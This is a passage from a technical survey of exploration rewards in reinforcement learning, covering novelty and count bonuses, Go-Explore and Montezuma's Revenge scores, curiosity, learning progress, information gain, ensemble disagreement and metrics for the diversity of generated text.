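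Prediction error is a risky measure of novelty when the target is partly random, since the agent may be drawn to noise (the noisy-TV problem). Here the target is a fixed function of the frame, so f̂ can in principle learn it. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training does not generalise well enough for f̂ to copy f on frames it has never seen, which would make the bonus vanish too soon. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) nevertheless lists a fading signal and sensitivity to the random network's setup as the method's two serious drawbacks. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses another weakness, inconsistent bonuses, by drawing the target outputs from a normal distribution. This allows a more exact analysis of how the bonus shrinks, though it assumes that the outputs for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states.

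### Novelty over a lifetime and within an episode

A bonus can compare a state with everything the agent has ever seen (lifetime novelty) or only with what it has seen in the current episode, such as one game (episodic novelty). *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) gives a simple case where lifetime novelty is necessary. An agent faces M corridors, one of which ends in a reward, and each episode is just long enough to walk down one corridor. With only an episodic bonus, every corridor counts as equally new at the start of each episode, so the agent has no reason to switch and its chance of success is 1/M. With a lifetime bonus, the bonus in the first corridor runs out and the agent moves on to the next. The lifetime bonus also succeeded in two environments with unlimited variations.

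Lifetime novelty has the opposite weakness. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, point out that once a state's novelty has gone, the agent has no incentive to go back there, even if unexplored territory lies beyond it. Their agent multiplies the two kinds of novelty:

rⁱ = r_episodic × min{max{α, 1}, 5}

The episodic part is a count bonus, 1/√n, where n is a pseudo-count that the agent computes from the similarity between the current state and its nearest neighbours in a memory that is emptied before each episode. The lifetime part, α, comes from random network distillation and equals 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the state's prediction error exceeds the running average. The reward is the episodic bonus multiplied by α, or by 1 if α is lower. If a state has an episodic bonus of 0.5 and an error two standard deviations above average, then α = 3 and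 the reward is 1.5. After many episodes α falls to 1 or below, and the reward for the same state, with the same episodic bonus, is 0.5.

Because the lifetime factor never drops below 1, the novelty reward never disappears, and an agent that followed it would explore forever. Badia and colleagues therefore trained 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight β on the novelty reward. One policy has β = 0 and plays only for the game's score. With a single policy, the lifetime factor raised the average score in Montezuma's Revenge from about 3,000 to 8,700. In Pitfall!, the average was higher without the factor (15,200) than with it (9,400), although scores varied widely between runs.

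### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years, Montezuma's Revenge was the standard test of these measures. The player explores a pyramid of rooms full of traps, and points are very rare. To earn the first points, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, go down another ladder, get past a moving enemy and climb again to reach a key, as *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent acting at random finds that key about once in a few hundred thousand steps. DQN, the first deep learning agent to play many Atari games well, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

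Later parts of the first level require planning as well as luck. The level has 24 rooms, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) notes that the player must visit at least 15 of them to pass it. The player also needs three of the four keys and must save two of them until near the end, even though using them on earlier doors would earn points immediately.

The table lists scores from the research papers and shows whether each method also used the game's points as a reward.

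| Method | Score | Did the game's points also serve as a reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Average human player | 4,753 | |
| PPO, a standard learning method, with no bonus | 2,497 | Yes, they were the only reward |
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 6,600 in the best run | Yes |
| Random network distillation alone (2018) | best return of 6,700 in 4 of 5 runs | No |
| Random network distillation plus points (2018) | 8,152 on average | Yes |
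| Never Give Up (2020) | about 10,400 on average | Yes |
| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 on average | Yes |
| Go-Explore, cells made from shrunken images (2020) | 43,791 on average | Yes, to choose routes and to train the final policy |
| Go-Explore, cells chosen by hand (2020) | 1,731,645 on average | Yes, in the same two ways |

Only the run with random network distillation alone tests novelty as a substitute for the task reward. One such agent found 21 rooms without being rewarded for points. Its score still rose, because keys open doors to new rooms and the game gives points along that path. The score didn't stay high, because an agent that has picked up a key many times gets no novelty reward for doing it again. When points were added to the reward, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally passed the level. Never Give Up gave a similar result on five games where points are plentiful,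 beating the human average across the five without any reward for points. Badia and colleagues attribute this to the general usefulness of staying alive and exploring what the agent can control.

Burda and colleagues also found that the agent explores more if its novelty return continues past "game over". If the return ends there, an agent that dies loses all future bonuses, so it avoids risky manoeuvres. If the return continues, the agent loses only the time it takes to get back. They still ended the return from game points at "game over", since an agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

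*Agent57* (Badia, Piot et al., 2020) built on Never Give Up and introduced the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. At the start of each episode, a controller picks one of 32 combinations of novelty weight and discount factor. It learns from the game's points which combinations work, so the task reward also determines how exploratory the agent should be. Agent57 also uses separate networks to predict points and novelty, which helped in a toy example. An agent in an empty room earns a reward of 1 for stepping on a coin, which ends the episode. If its novelty bonus is large, the agent avoids the coin so that it can keep visiting new squares. Never Give Up's single network had trouble learning both to collect the coin and to avoid it, while the separate networks learned both well.

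The rising scores do not show that measures of novelty kept getting better, because the amount of training and the learning algorithms also changed. Pseudo-counts reached a score of 6,600 within 100 million frames, whereas random network distillation used about 2 billion frames and Never Give Up used 35 billion. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) held the algorithm fixed and changed only the bonus. The newer bonuses brought no significant gain on Montezuma's Revenge, and on games that are easy to explore, a bonus could do worse than occasional random actions.

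Researchers still use the game as a test. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that an agent given a bonus for learning progress began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), whose method uses uncertainty to guide a search through a tree of game states, reports an undocumented bug. If the player touches a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so an agent can repeat this indefinitely without leaving the level, and a high score is not always a sign of exploration.

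### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore uses novelty differently. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes the failures of earlier agents to two problems, detachment and derailment. In detachment, the agent uses up the bonus on the way to a frontier, turns to something else and then has no reward to lead it back. In derailment, the agent tries to return to a promising state, but its random exploratory actions throw it off course before it arrives.

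Their algorithm keeps an archive of cells, where a cell is a group of similar states, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring, for instance by reloading a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there, in Atari with 100 mostly repeated random actions.
4. Add any new cell to the archive, and replace the stored route to a known cell if the new route has a higher score or is shorter.

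In the basic version of Go-Explore, a cell is a shrunken grey image of the screen, so frames that look alike share a cell. The method resembles MAP-Elites, but its archive holds places to continue from rather than finished behaviours. No agent learns from a novelty reward in this phase, since novelty only determines what enters the archive. A second phase trains a policy to imitate the best routes while the game randomly repeats some of its actions, so that the policy can't just memorise button presses.

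The clearest evidence for returning to a visited state before exploring comes from a simulated robot arm that must put an object on a particular shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues also trained an agent on a count bonus that used the same cells as Go-Explore. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase used, this agent had found no task reward and only a fraction of the cells. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Since the cells were the same, a better measure of novelty would not explain the difference between the two methods.

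An agent in the real world cannot reload a saved state. One version of Go-Explore instead learns a policy for travelling back to a chosen cell. With cells defined by hand-chosen features, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far below the 1.7 million of the version that reloads but more than nine times the score of Never Give Up, which had no hand-chosen features. Returning to a cell before exploring from it therefore seems to help even when the agent cannot reload.

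### New but useless

None of these measures reflects how useful a state is. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often started jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Such moments are dangerous and hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them and they keep earning a bonus. The agent also rarely saved its keys for the last two doors, because the novelty beyond them was too distant to outweigh the points it would earn by using the keys immediately.

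The alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues is another case. Over a long enough run, a pseudo-count bonus favours the machine's display over the informative inspection. Rewarding entropy can fail too. In another of their examples, which has three states, every policy that maximises the discounted entropy of its visits moves to a random state and stays there instead of running a test that would show how the world works.

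Every measure also depends on the features it compares. In an experiment with no task reward, Badia and colleagues placed agents in mazes whose walls changed colour at random at every step. An agent that compared states through an untrained random network could collect novelty rewards by stepping back and forth between two squares, since the colours were always new. Never Give Up instead learns its features by predicting which action led from one frame to the next. Wall colours do not help with that prediction, so the network learns to ignore them, and the agent explored each maze branch by branch. However, these features can miss effects that take more than two steps to appear. The researchers also suspect that in Pitfall!, an on-screen timer made old rooms look new, while different rooms looked too similar to earn much of a bonus.

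Go-Explore's two scores on Montezuma's Revenge show how much the choice of features can matter. With cells made from shrunken images, it averaged 43,791 points. When the researchers defined a cell by the level, the room, the player's position and the keys in hand, and used this knowledge to choose where to return, the average rose about fortyfold and passed the human world record of 1.2 million. *TopoExplore* (2026) still uses the same hand-picked features for this game. The features don't specify how to win, but someone who knows the game chose them, much as Lehman and Stanley chose final position for their maze.

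## How does an agent tell learning from mere surprise?

A novelty reward depends on where the agent has been, whereas a surprise reward depends on how badly the agent predicted what happened next, so it needs a model of the environment rather than a record of visits. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can learn to play many video games without ever seeing the score. But some errors never go away, such as wrong guesses about a coin toss, and the agent can keep getting rewarded for them. Researchers have therefore designed rewards based only on what the agent can still learn, using learning progress, information gain or disagreement between several models.

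### Rewarding prediction errors

An agent that sees images could earn a reward for every pixel it predicts wrongly. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of leaves moving in a breeze to show the problem with this reward. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be, so its error stays high and it keeps watching, although the leaves have no effect on it. A better model would predict only what the agent can control and what can affect the agent, such as a car driven by someone else.

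Their intrinsic curiosity module approximates this with neural networks that learn while the agent explores. At each step:

1. An encoder φ reduces the images before and after the action, s(t) and s(t+1), to short lists of numbers called features.
2. An inverse model receives both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder, so the features come to hold whatever helps to identify the action. The leaves don't help, so the encoder has no reason to record them.
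3. A forward model receives the first list and the action, and predicts the second list. Call its prediction φ̂(s(t+1)).
4. The agent earns the squared error of that prediction:

rⁱ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s(t+1)) − φ(s(t+1))‖²

where η sets the size of the reward. Never Give Up later learned its features with the same kind of inverse model.

Pathak and colleagues first used this reward as a bonus in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where the agent earned a task reward of 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away, a standard learning algorithm never learned to reach the vest, while the same algorithm with curiosity always did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in about two-thirds of runs. It also got a perfect score when white noise filled 40 percent of its view, though the noise badly hurt an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels.

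With no task reward, the curious agent crossed more than 30 percent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early confined it to scenes it already knew. It never got past a pit that requires 15 to 20 key presses in the right order. It fell in and died every time, so it had no evidence that there was anything on the other side. A curiosity reward can therefore be too rare to learn from, just like a task reward.

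Some of what the agent learned on the first level carried over to the third. It travelled 319 units there without any practice on that level, compared with 42 for an agent that had trained only on the third. But further training on the third level, again with curiosity alone, cut the distance to 98. The agent had reached a point it couldn't pass and could already predict everything up to there, so it earned almost no reward and its skills decayed.

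### Fifty-four environments without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested prediction error as the only reward in 48 Atari games and six other environments. The researchers hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal part of the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent that earns 1 point for every moment it stays alive will get a high score without any curiosity. With the signal hidden, death only returns the agent to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because the start was familiar and predictable, so it earned them little reward.

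Agents with features from an inverse model scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75 percent of the Atari games, and agents with features from an untrained random network did so in 70 percent. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. With 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. running in parallel, the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies eventually grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

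Beating random play is a weak test, although some of the curious agent's scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the game score itself. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, it did worse than random play. The researchers suggest that curiosity suits games because designers build them to lead players from one new thing to the next, so seeking surprise often earns points too. In Breakout, for example, knocking out bricks earns points and leaves more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict. This link between surprise and points may not hold in environments that nobody designed for players.

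### The noisy-TV problem

The games contained little randomness, so the researchers built a more random test. They began with a nine-room maze that gave a task reward only at the goal. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. Then the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs.

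An inverse model does not solve this problem. It filters out leaves because they move regardless of what the agent does, but the picture on the television changes because the agent pressed a button. A changed picture helps the inverse model identify that action, so the features may record the picture, and the forward model cannot predict which picture will come next.

If the model gave an event probability p, the surprise of that event is −log₂ p bits. A fair coin has p = 0.5, so every toss gives 1 bit of surprise, even to an agent that knows the coin is fair. A television with 32 equally likely channels gives 5 bits at every press of the button. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button forever gives a discounted total of 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 bits. A new room that surprises the agent by 50 bits in total before it becomes familiar gives at most 50, so staying at the television is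 the better choice for an agent that maximises surprise.

A better model would not help either, because even a perfect one cannot predict random events. The researchers point out that events that aren't random also remain unpredictable if the model is too simple, learns badly or has only partial information about the situation.

A lamp that flashes in a regular pattern is at first as surprising as the coin. The model gives each flash a probability of 0.5, so the surprise is 1 bit. With practice the probability rises to 0.9 and the surprise falls to 0.15 bits. The difference between the lamp and the coin appears only as the model learns.

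### Learning progress

Learning progress pays for the fall in surprise. If x is what the agent observed, the reward is

r = log₂ p_new(x) − log₂ p_old(x)

where p_old is the model's probability before it learned from the observation and p_new the probability afterwards. The coin stays at 0.5 and pays nothing. The lamp pays log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.85 bits in total, however many small steps the improvement takes. After that it is boring, because there is nothing left to learn.

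Schmidhuber's 1991 design was an early form of this idea, which *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) restates in terms of data compression. A model that predicts well can store its observations in fewer bits by giving short codes to likely events. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves when a better model re-encodes its past observations. The agent gets no reward from a dark room, which it can already compress almost completely, or from white noise, which nobody can compress. Discovering the law of gravity would bring a large reward, because a short formula lets the agent store countless observations of falling objects in fewer bits.

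Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) applied the idea to robots in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. Their mechanism steers a robot towards activities in which its predictions are improving. Oudeyer and Kaplan also classified such rewards. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises their scheme, in which a reward proportional to the improvement in prediction is knowledge-based and rewards for competence form a separate class.

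The formula has a small flaw because it tests the new model on the observation it has just learned from. Suppose the model estimates the coin's odds from 10 heads in 20 tosses. Whichever side comes up next, the estimate for that side rises from 10/20 to 11/21, and the agent receives a reward of 0.07 bits. After 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses, the reward for the next toss is less than 0.001 bits, so the agent does lose interest in the coin, but only gradually.

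The computation required has been a bigger obstacle. The agent has to train its model while exploring and compare the model's predictions before and after each update. In Schmidhuber's version, the agent also stores its entire history and re-encodes it. When Pathak and colleagues published the curiosity module in 2017, they knew of no practical way to measure learning progress, which is partly why they rewarded prediction errors and tried to filter out the noise.

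*Beyond Noisy-TVs* describes a cheaper method that needs only two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other learns to predict how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − ε

where ε is the logarithm of the first network's current error, and g(o, a) is the second network's estimate of that logarithm before the update, given the observation o and the action a. In front of a television, the expected error and the actual error are the same on average, so the rewards average out to about zero.

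The researchers also prove that, for a simple kind of noise, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information the model gains, and is zero only when the model gains none. Their conclusion that a higher reward means a greater gain goes beyond what they proved, because a lower limit on the reward does not guarantee that the more informative of two experiences earns more.

### Information gain

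Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the environment works. Write θ for one possible account of the environment. The agent gives each account a probability, p_before(θ), and revises it to p_after(θ) when it sees what happened. The gain is

D = Σ p_after(θ) log₂ [p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)]

summed over all the accounts. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old.

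Suppose a button either always lights a lamp or lights it at random half the time, and the agent considers the two possibilities equally likely. It expects the lamp to light with probability 0.75. If the lamp lights, the probability of "always" rises to 2/3, an information gain of 0.08 bits. If the lamp stays dark, the agent knows the button is random, a gain of 1 bit. On average, the first press gives 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.31 bits.

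The average surprise of that press is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.5 bits is randomness that no learning can remove, because there is a 50 percent chance that the button is random, and a random button has 1 bit of unpredictability per press. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, an ideal predictor's expected surprise equals its expected information gain plus irreducible randomness. Once the lamp has failed to light, the agent gains no more information from the button, but each press still gives 1 bit of surprise. In an environment without randomness, surprise and information gain give equal rewards on average, which fits the success of surprise in video games.

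Information gain is easy to calculate for two accounts of a button but very hard for a neural network, where θ is the complete set of weights and an exact calculation would have to cover every possible setting of them. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates the agent's beliefs with a separate bell curve for each weight. The network stores a mean and a spread for each curve, and after each observation the program estimates how far the curves would shift. The researchers added a reward based on this estimate to rare task rewards in simulations of a car in a valley, a swinging pole and a running creature. Their agents did significantly better than agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements and almost never reached the goals.

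Houthooft and colleagues also show that compression progress is nearly the same as information gain. If the approximation is perfect, the bits saved equal the divergence that measures information gain, but with the old and new beliefs swapped. They found no significant difference between the two versions in experiments. Methods of this kind still need a lot of computation for agents that see images. In the maze with the vest, VIME scored 46 percent on average and the curiosity module scored 100, although the two agents used different learning algorithms.

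### Disagreement between models

Another way to estimate what an agent has yet to learn is to train several models and see whether they agree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used an ensemble of five forward models. Each starts with different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. For a state s and an action a, the reward is the variance of their predictions:

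r = (1/k) [‖f₁(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖² + … + ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²]

where f₁ to fₖ are the k models' predictions and f̄ is their average.

Before training, five models predicting a pixel that is randomly 0 or 1 might output 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which have a variance of 0.08. After enough examples, they all predict the average, 0.5, so the variance falls to zero while the squared prediction error stays at 0.25. An agent rewarded for the models' disagreement therefore stops earning reward from the pixel, while one rewarded for a single model's error keeps earning it indefinitely. The same should hold for things that are too hard to predict, such as how each key in a bunch moves when a robot picks up the bunch. However, the models can also agree on a wrong prediction, in which case the reward disappears too soon.

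In a maze with a television whose channel the agent could change, an agent with a disagreement bonus did better than one with a prediction-error bonus. Without the television, they did equally well. The disagreement agents also did better in Atari games that randomly repeated some of the player's actions.

The disagreement formula doesn't include the next observation, so an agent can calculate its reward for an action before taking it, and can adjust its policy directly instead of by trial and error. Pathak and colleagues used this method to train a real robot arm with no task reward. After 700 interactions, the arm touched objects it had never seen in 67 percent of its actions, compared with 17 percent for random actions and 1 percent for an arm that was rewarded for prediction error and trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The two trained arms differed in reward and training method,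 so the result doesn't show how much the reward alone contributed. Plan2Explore later combined disagreement with a learned world model.

An ensemble needs more memory and computation than a single model. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared an ensemble that had 26.47 million parameters with a curiosity module that had 2.65 million in its forward model and another 2.21 million for learning features.

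*Beyond Noisy-TVs* compared several of these rewards in a simulation of a car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many it visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers.

| Reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
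| Learning progress (two networks) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Prediction error was among the best rewards without noise but the worst of these four with it. With noise, learning progress and disagreement are too close to rank, because each figure is an average of only five runs and the results for learning progress varied widely. Without noise, learning progress explored clearly less than disagreement. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, learning progress was best in both noisy versions, but another method was best without noise.

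### Can a sequence model measure information gain?

Elmoznino and colleagues wanted to measure learning without retraining a model at every step. They used in-context learning, the ability of models such as large language models to adapt their predictions to examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. They trained a sequence model on many episodes from a family of environments and then froze it. Given the start of a new episode, the model predicts what comes next, and its predictions improve as the episode goes on. An ideal model predicts as if it were revising its beliefs about θ, although it never outputs those beliefs.

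This suggests a simple way to value an observation. Erase it from the model's input and see how much worse the model predicts the rest of the episode. In symbols, the reward for observation s(t) is the sum, over every later observation s(t′), of

log p(s(t′) | history) − log p(s(t′) | history without s(t))

The main theoretical result is that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions has an average that equals the information gain in every environment. The proof constructs two families of environments for which the reward has the same average but the information gain differs.

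An observation can improve an agent's later predictions by teaching it how the environment works or by telling it where it is now. Someone who knows a building perfectly can still use the number on a door to predict what is round the corner, but reading the number teaches them nothing about the building. The erasure reward counts both kinds of improvement, and longer episodes do not remove the excess reward for information about location. Elmoznino and colleagues show that a reward could avoid this by counting only predictions about the very distant future, but current sequence models handle such long gaps poorly.

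Information gain is easier to estimate when nothing carries over from one step to the next, as in a series of separate laboratory tests where each result depends on the test and the unknown facts but not on the previous result. The erasure reward then underestimates information gain, because the episode may end before everything learned from an observation has improved a prediction. This shortfall shrinks toward zero as the remaining episode gets longer. A second reward, learning progress, can also be used in this setting, because researchers can have the model predict the result of repeating the same test. It overestimates information gain, for the same reason that the tally of coin tosses kept producing a small reward. This excess also shrinks toward zero, but only as the information gain itself does.

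Elmoznino and colleagues tested surprise and these two rewards in three such settings:

- In the first, a policy chose points on a map at which to measure an unknown function. The measurements were much noisier on some squares of a checkerboard than on others. The policy trained on surprise went to the noisy squares, and the more reward it earned, the worse its data became for predicting the function. It ended up significantly worse than random choice. The other two rewards did as well as training directly on the test score.
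- The second was Mastermind, in which a player guesses a secret code of coloured pegs. Surprise was nearly optimal in the ordinary game. In a noisy version, the game replaced pegs of one colour with random colours before judging the guess, and surprise fell below random guessing while the other two rewards still did well.
- In the third, Alchemy, a policy had to discover how potions transform stones. Surprise again did well until one type of stone produced random results, and then did worse than random choice. The erasure reward gave the best results in the noisy version.

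All three experiments tested the favourable case without carry-over, so they do not show how the method would work in a maze or a video game. The sequence model also learned from random actions, and its predictions may be worse on the unusual data that a curious policy collects. Large language models would have broader knowledge, but their stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

### The best reward depends on the aim

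Calling information gain the ideal reward assumes that the agent's purpose is to learn how its environment works. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents with three aims: to find every state quickly, to build an accurate model, and to keep visiting all states equally often. The last aim is useful when something valuable may later appear in a place the agent has already explored.

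They compared novelty, surprise and information gain with three other rewards. Empowerment rewards states in which the agent has many options with predictable results. The maximum occupancy principle combines surprise with a reward for varied actions. Successor-predecessor exploration rewards rarely visited states and bottlenecks that lead to isolated regions.

The agents explored artificial worlds of 100 states, made of rooms and corridors. Some worlds had a "sink", a room that many actions led into. Some had a "source", a room with exits to many distant places, and some had a room where actions led to random neighbouring states. Across 135 variations, information gain was the best of the six on average for finding states and building an accurate model, and novelty was the best for visiting states evenly.

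Results varied widely between environments, which the averages don't show. In worlds with a sink, novelty was best at finding new states, because agents seeking surprise or information gain tried every action and kept falling into the sink. In worlds with a source, agents had to visit the same room many times to learn an accurate model, and novelty discouraged repeat visits. When the researchers rearranged the states from a line into a branching tree, novelty went from one of the best rewards for finding states to one of the worst. An experiment in a single maze is therefore weak evidence that one reward is better in general.

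As expected, surprise-seeking agents spent much of their time in the random room once they knew their world. Yet when the researchers calculated both rewards for an agent that moved at random and was still learning, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87. Two rewards can look almost the same in recorded data and still lead to very different behaviour, because an agent that maximises a reward seeks out the places where the two differ.

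Agents that sought information gain began to act at random once there was nothing left to learn, because their reward fell to zero. Adding novelty kept them exploring. An equal mix of novelty and information gain came close to the best result for all three aims in every type of world. Empowerment did badly throughout, because an agent that doesn't yet know what its actions do in an unfamiliar place sees no options there. Empowerment is usually meant to keep an agent in control of a familiar environment, so this is not a fair test of its general value.

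Gruaz and colleagues also hid a task reward in these worlds. Information gain was best when the task reward was there from the start, or when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned its location. Novelty was best when the task reward appeared late and the agent had to find it unaided. A mixture of three parts information gain to one part novelty did nearly as well as the best exploration reward in each case. These agents had perfect memory, planned efficiently and could count every state, so the results may not carry over to agents that have to learn from images.

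## How is the novelty of generated text, code and images measured?

Novelty search can compare two maze robots by the distance between their positions. Texts, programs and pictures have no such coordinates, so anyone scoring their novelty must first decide what makes two of them different. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" share no words but give the same answer, while "Nothing, really" and "Pretty much everything" share no words and give opposite answers. Tevet and Berant call a text's meaning its content and the way it is expressed its form. Computers can easily compare form, but people looking for new ideas care about differences in content.

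### Overlapping word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n words in a row. The simplest measure of variety in a batch of texts is

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

Researchers usually credit the distinct-n metric to Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), who wanted to stop chatbots from giving bland replies such as "I don't know" to everything, in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Three copies of "I don't know" contain nine words, of which three are different, so their distinct-1 is 3/9 ≈ 0.33.

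Self-BLEU, from the benchmark *Texygen* (2018), compares each text with the rest of the batch. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many n-grams a text shares with reference texts. For N outputs y₁ to y_N,

Self-BLEU = (1/N) [BLEU(y₁, the others) + … + BLEU(y_N, the others)]

and a lower score means more variety. The result depends heavily on the length of the sequences. One text generator in *Texygen* scored 0.92 with sequences of up to two words, which looks like near-total repetition, and 0.41 with up to five.

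Both measures can improve when only the wording changes. "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" have a distinct-1 of 1, the highest possible score, and so does the pair with opposite meanings. Shorter answers also tend to raise distinct-n, because long texts have to repeat words like "the". *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) corrects for length by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number that a random text of the same length would contain on average, which is V[1 − (1 − 1/V)ᴹ] for M n-grams drawn from V possible ones. A generator can still score well on the corrected version by swapping in synonyms.

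### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, after training that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) measures the diversity of N research ideas as the average distance between pairs,

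D = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ (1 − zᵢ·zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the embedding of idea i, scaled to length 1, and the sum counts each pair once. The same study also records each idea's distance to its nearest neighbour, much as novelty search does.

Embedding distance is less affected by synonyms, but it still reflects style and layout. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), it ranked the model ernie-4.5 as the clearest outlier in content. On inspection, the distance came from long-winded answers and formatting. When Parikh limited every model to one word, ernie-4.5 was more conventional than most.

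The choice of embedding also determines which differences are measured, just as the behaviour description does for a robot. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding trained on meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With one trained on style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The models were therefore as varied as people by the first measure but far less varied by the second.

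### The Vendi score

Another weakness of average distance is that it hardly changes once a batch is fairly varied. If a batch contains m equally common kinds of output that have nothing in common, the average distance (counting each output's zero distance from itself) is 1 − 1/m. Doubling m from 2 to 4 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.75, but doubling m from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

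Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a solution from ecology, where researchers convert the mix of species in a habitat into an effective number of species. The user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical outputs and 0 for completely different ones. The program puts the similarities of all n outputs in an n × n table K, divides it by n and finds the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. The score is

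VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Take three outputs, of which the first two are identical and the third is wholly different. The table is

| | A | A again | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **A again** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After division by 3, its eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The nonzero ones here are the shares of the batch that A and B take up. The sum is 0.405 × 2/3 + 1.099 × 1/3 ≈ 0.637, and exp(0.637) ≈ 1.9, so the batch contains about 1.9 effective outputs. The score would be exactly 2 if A and B were equally common, and 3 if all three outputs had nothing in common.

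Replacing the second copy of A with a paraphrase whose similarity to A is 0.8 changes the eigenvalues to 0.6, 0.33 and 0.07. The score rises to about 2.3, although the batch still contains two ideas. Random strings of letters could score even higher, so Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds variants that give more or less weight to rare outputs, and recommends one kind for measuring diversity and another for detecting duplicates.

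The Vendi score can measure the variety of anything with a similarity function, including images. Some older image measures count how many labelled classes, such as the ten digits, a generator covers. Friedman and Dieng found that image generators could cover every class and still produce less variety than the original pictures had, because the generated images within a class were too alike.

### Judging whether two answers are equivalent

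Another approach checks whether two outputs count as the same answer. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to make the same judgement.

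To score a model, the program collects k answers to one prompt and sorts them into groups. It compares each new answer with a random member of each existing group, and starts a new group if it finds no match. The number of groups is the score, distinctₖ. A second score also takes quality into account:

utilityₖ = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ

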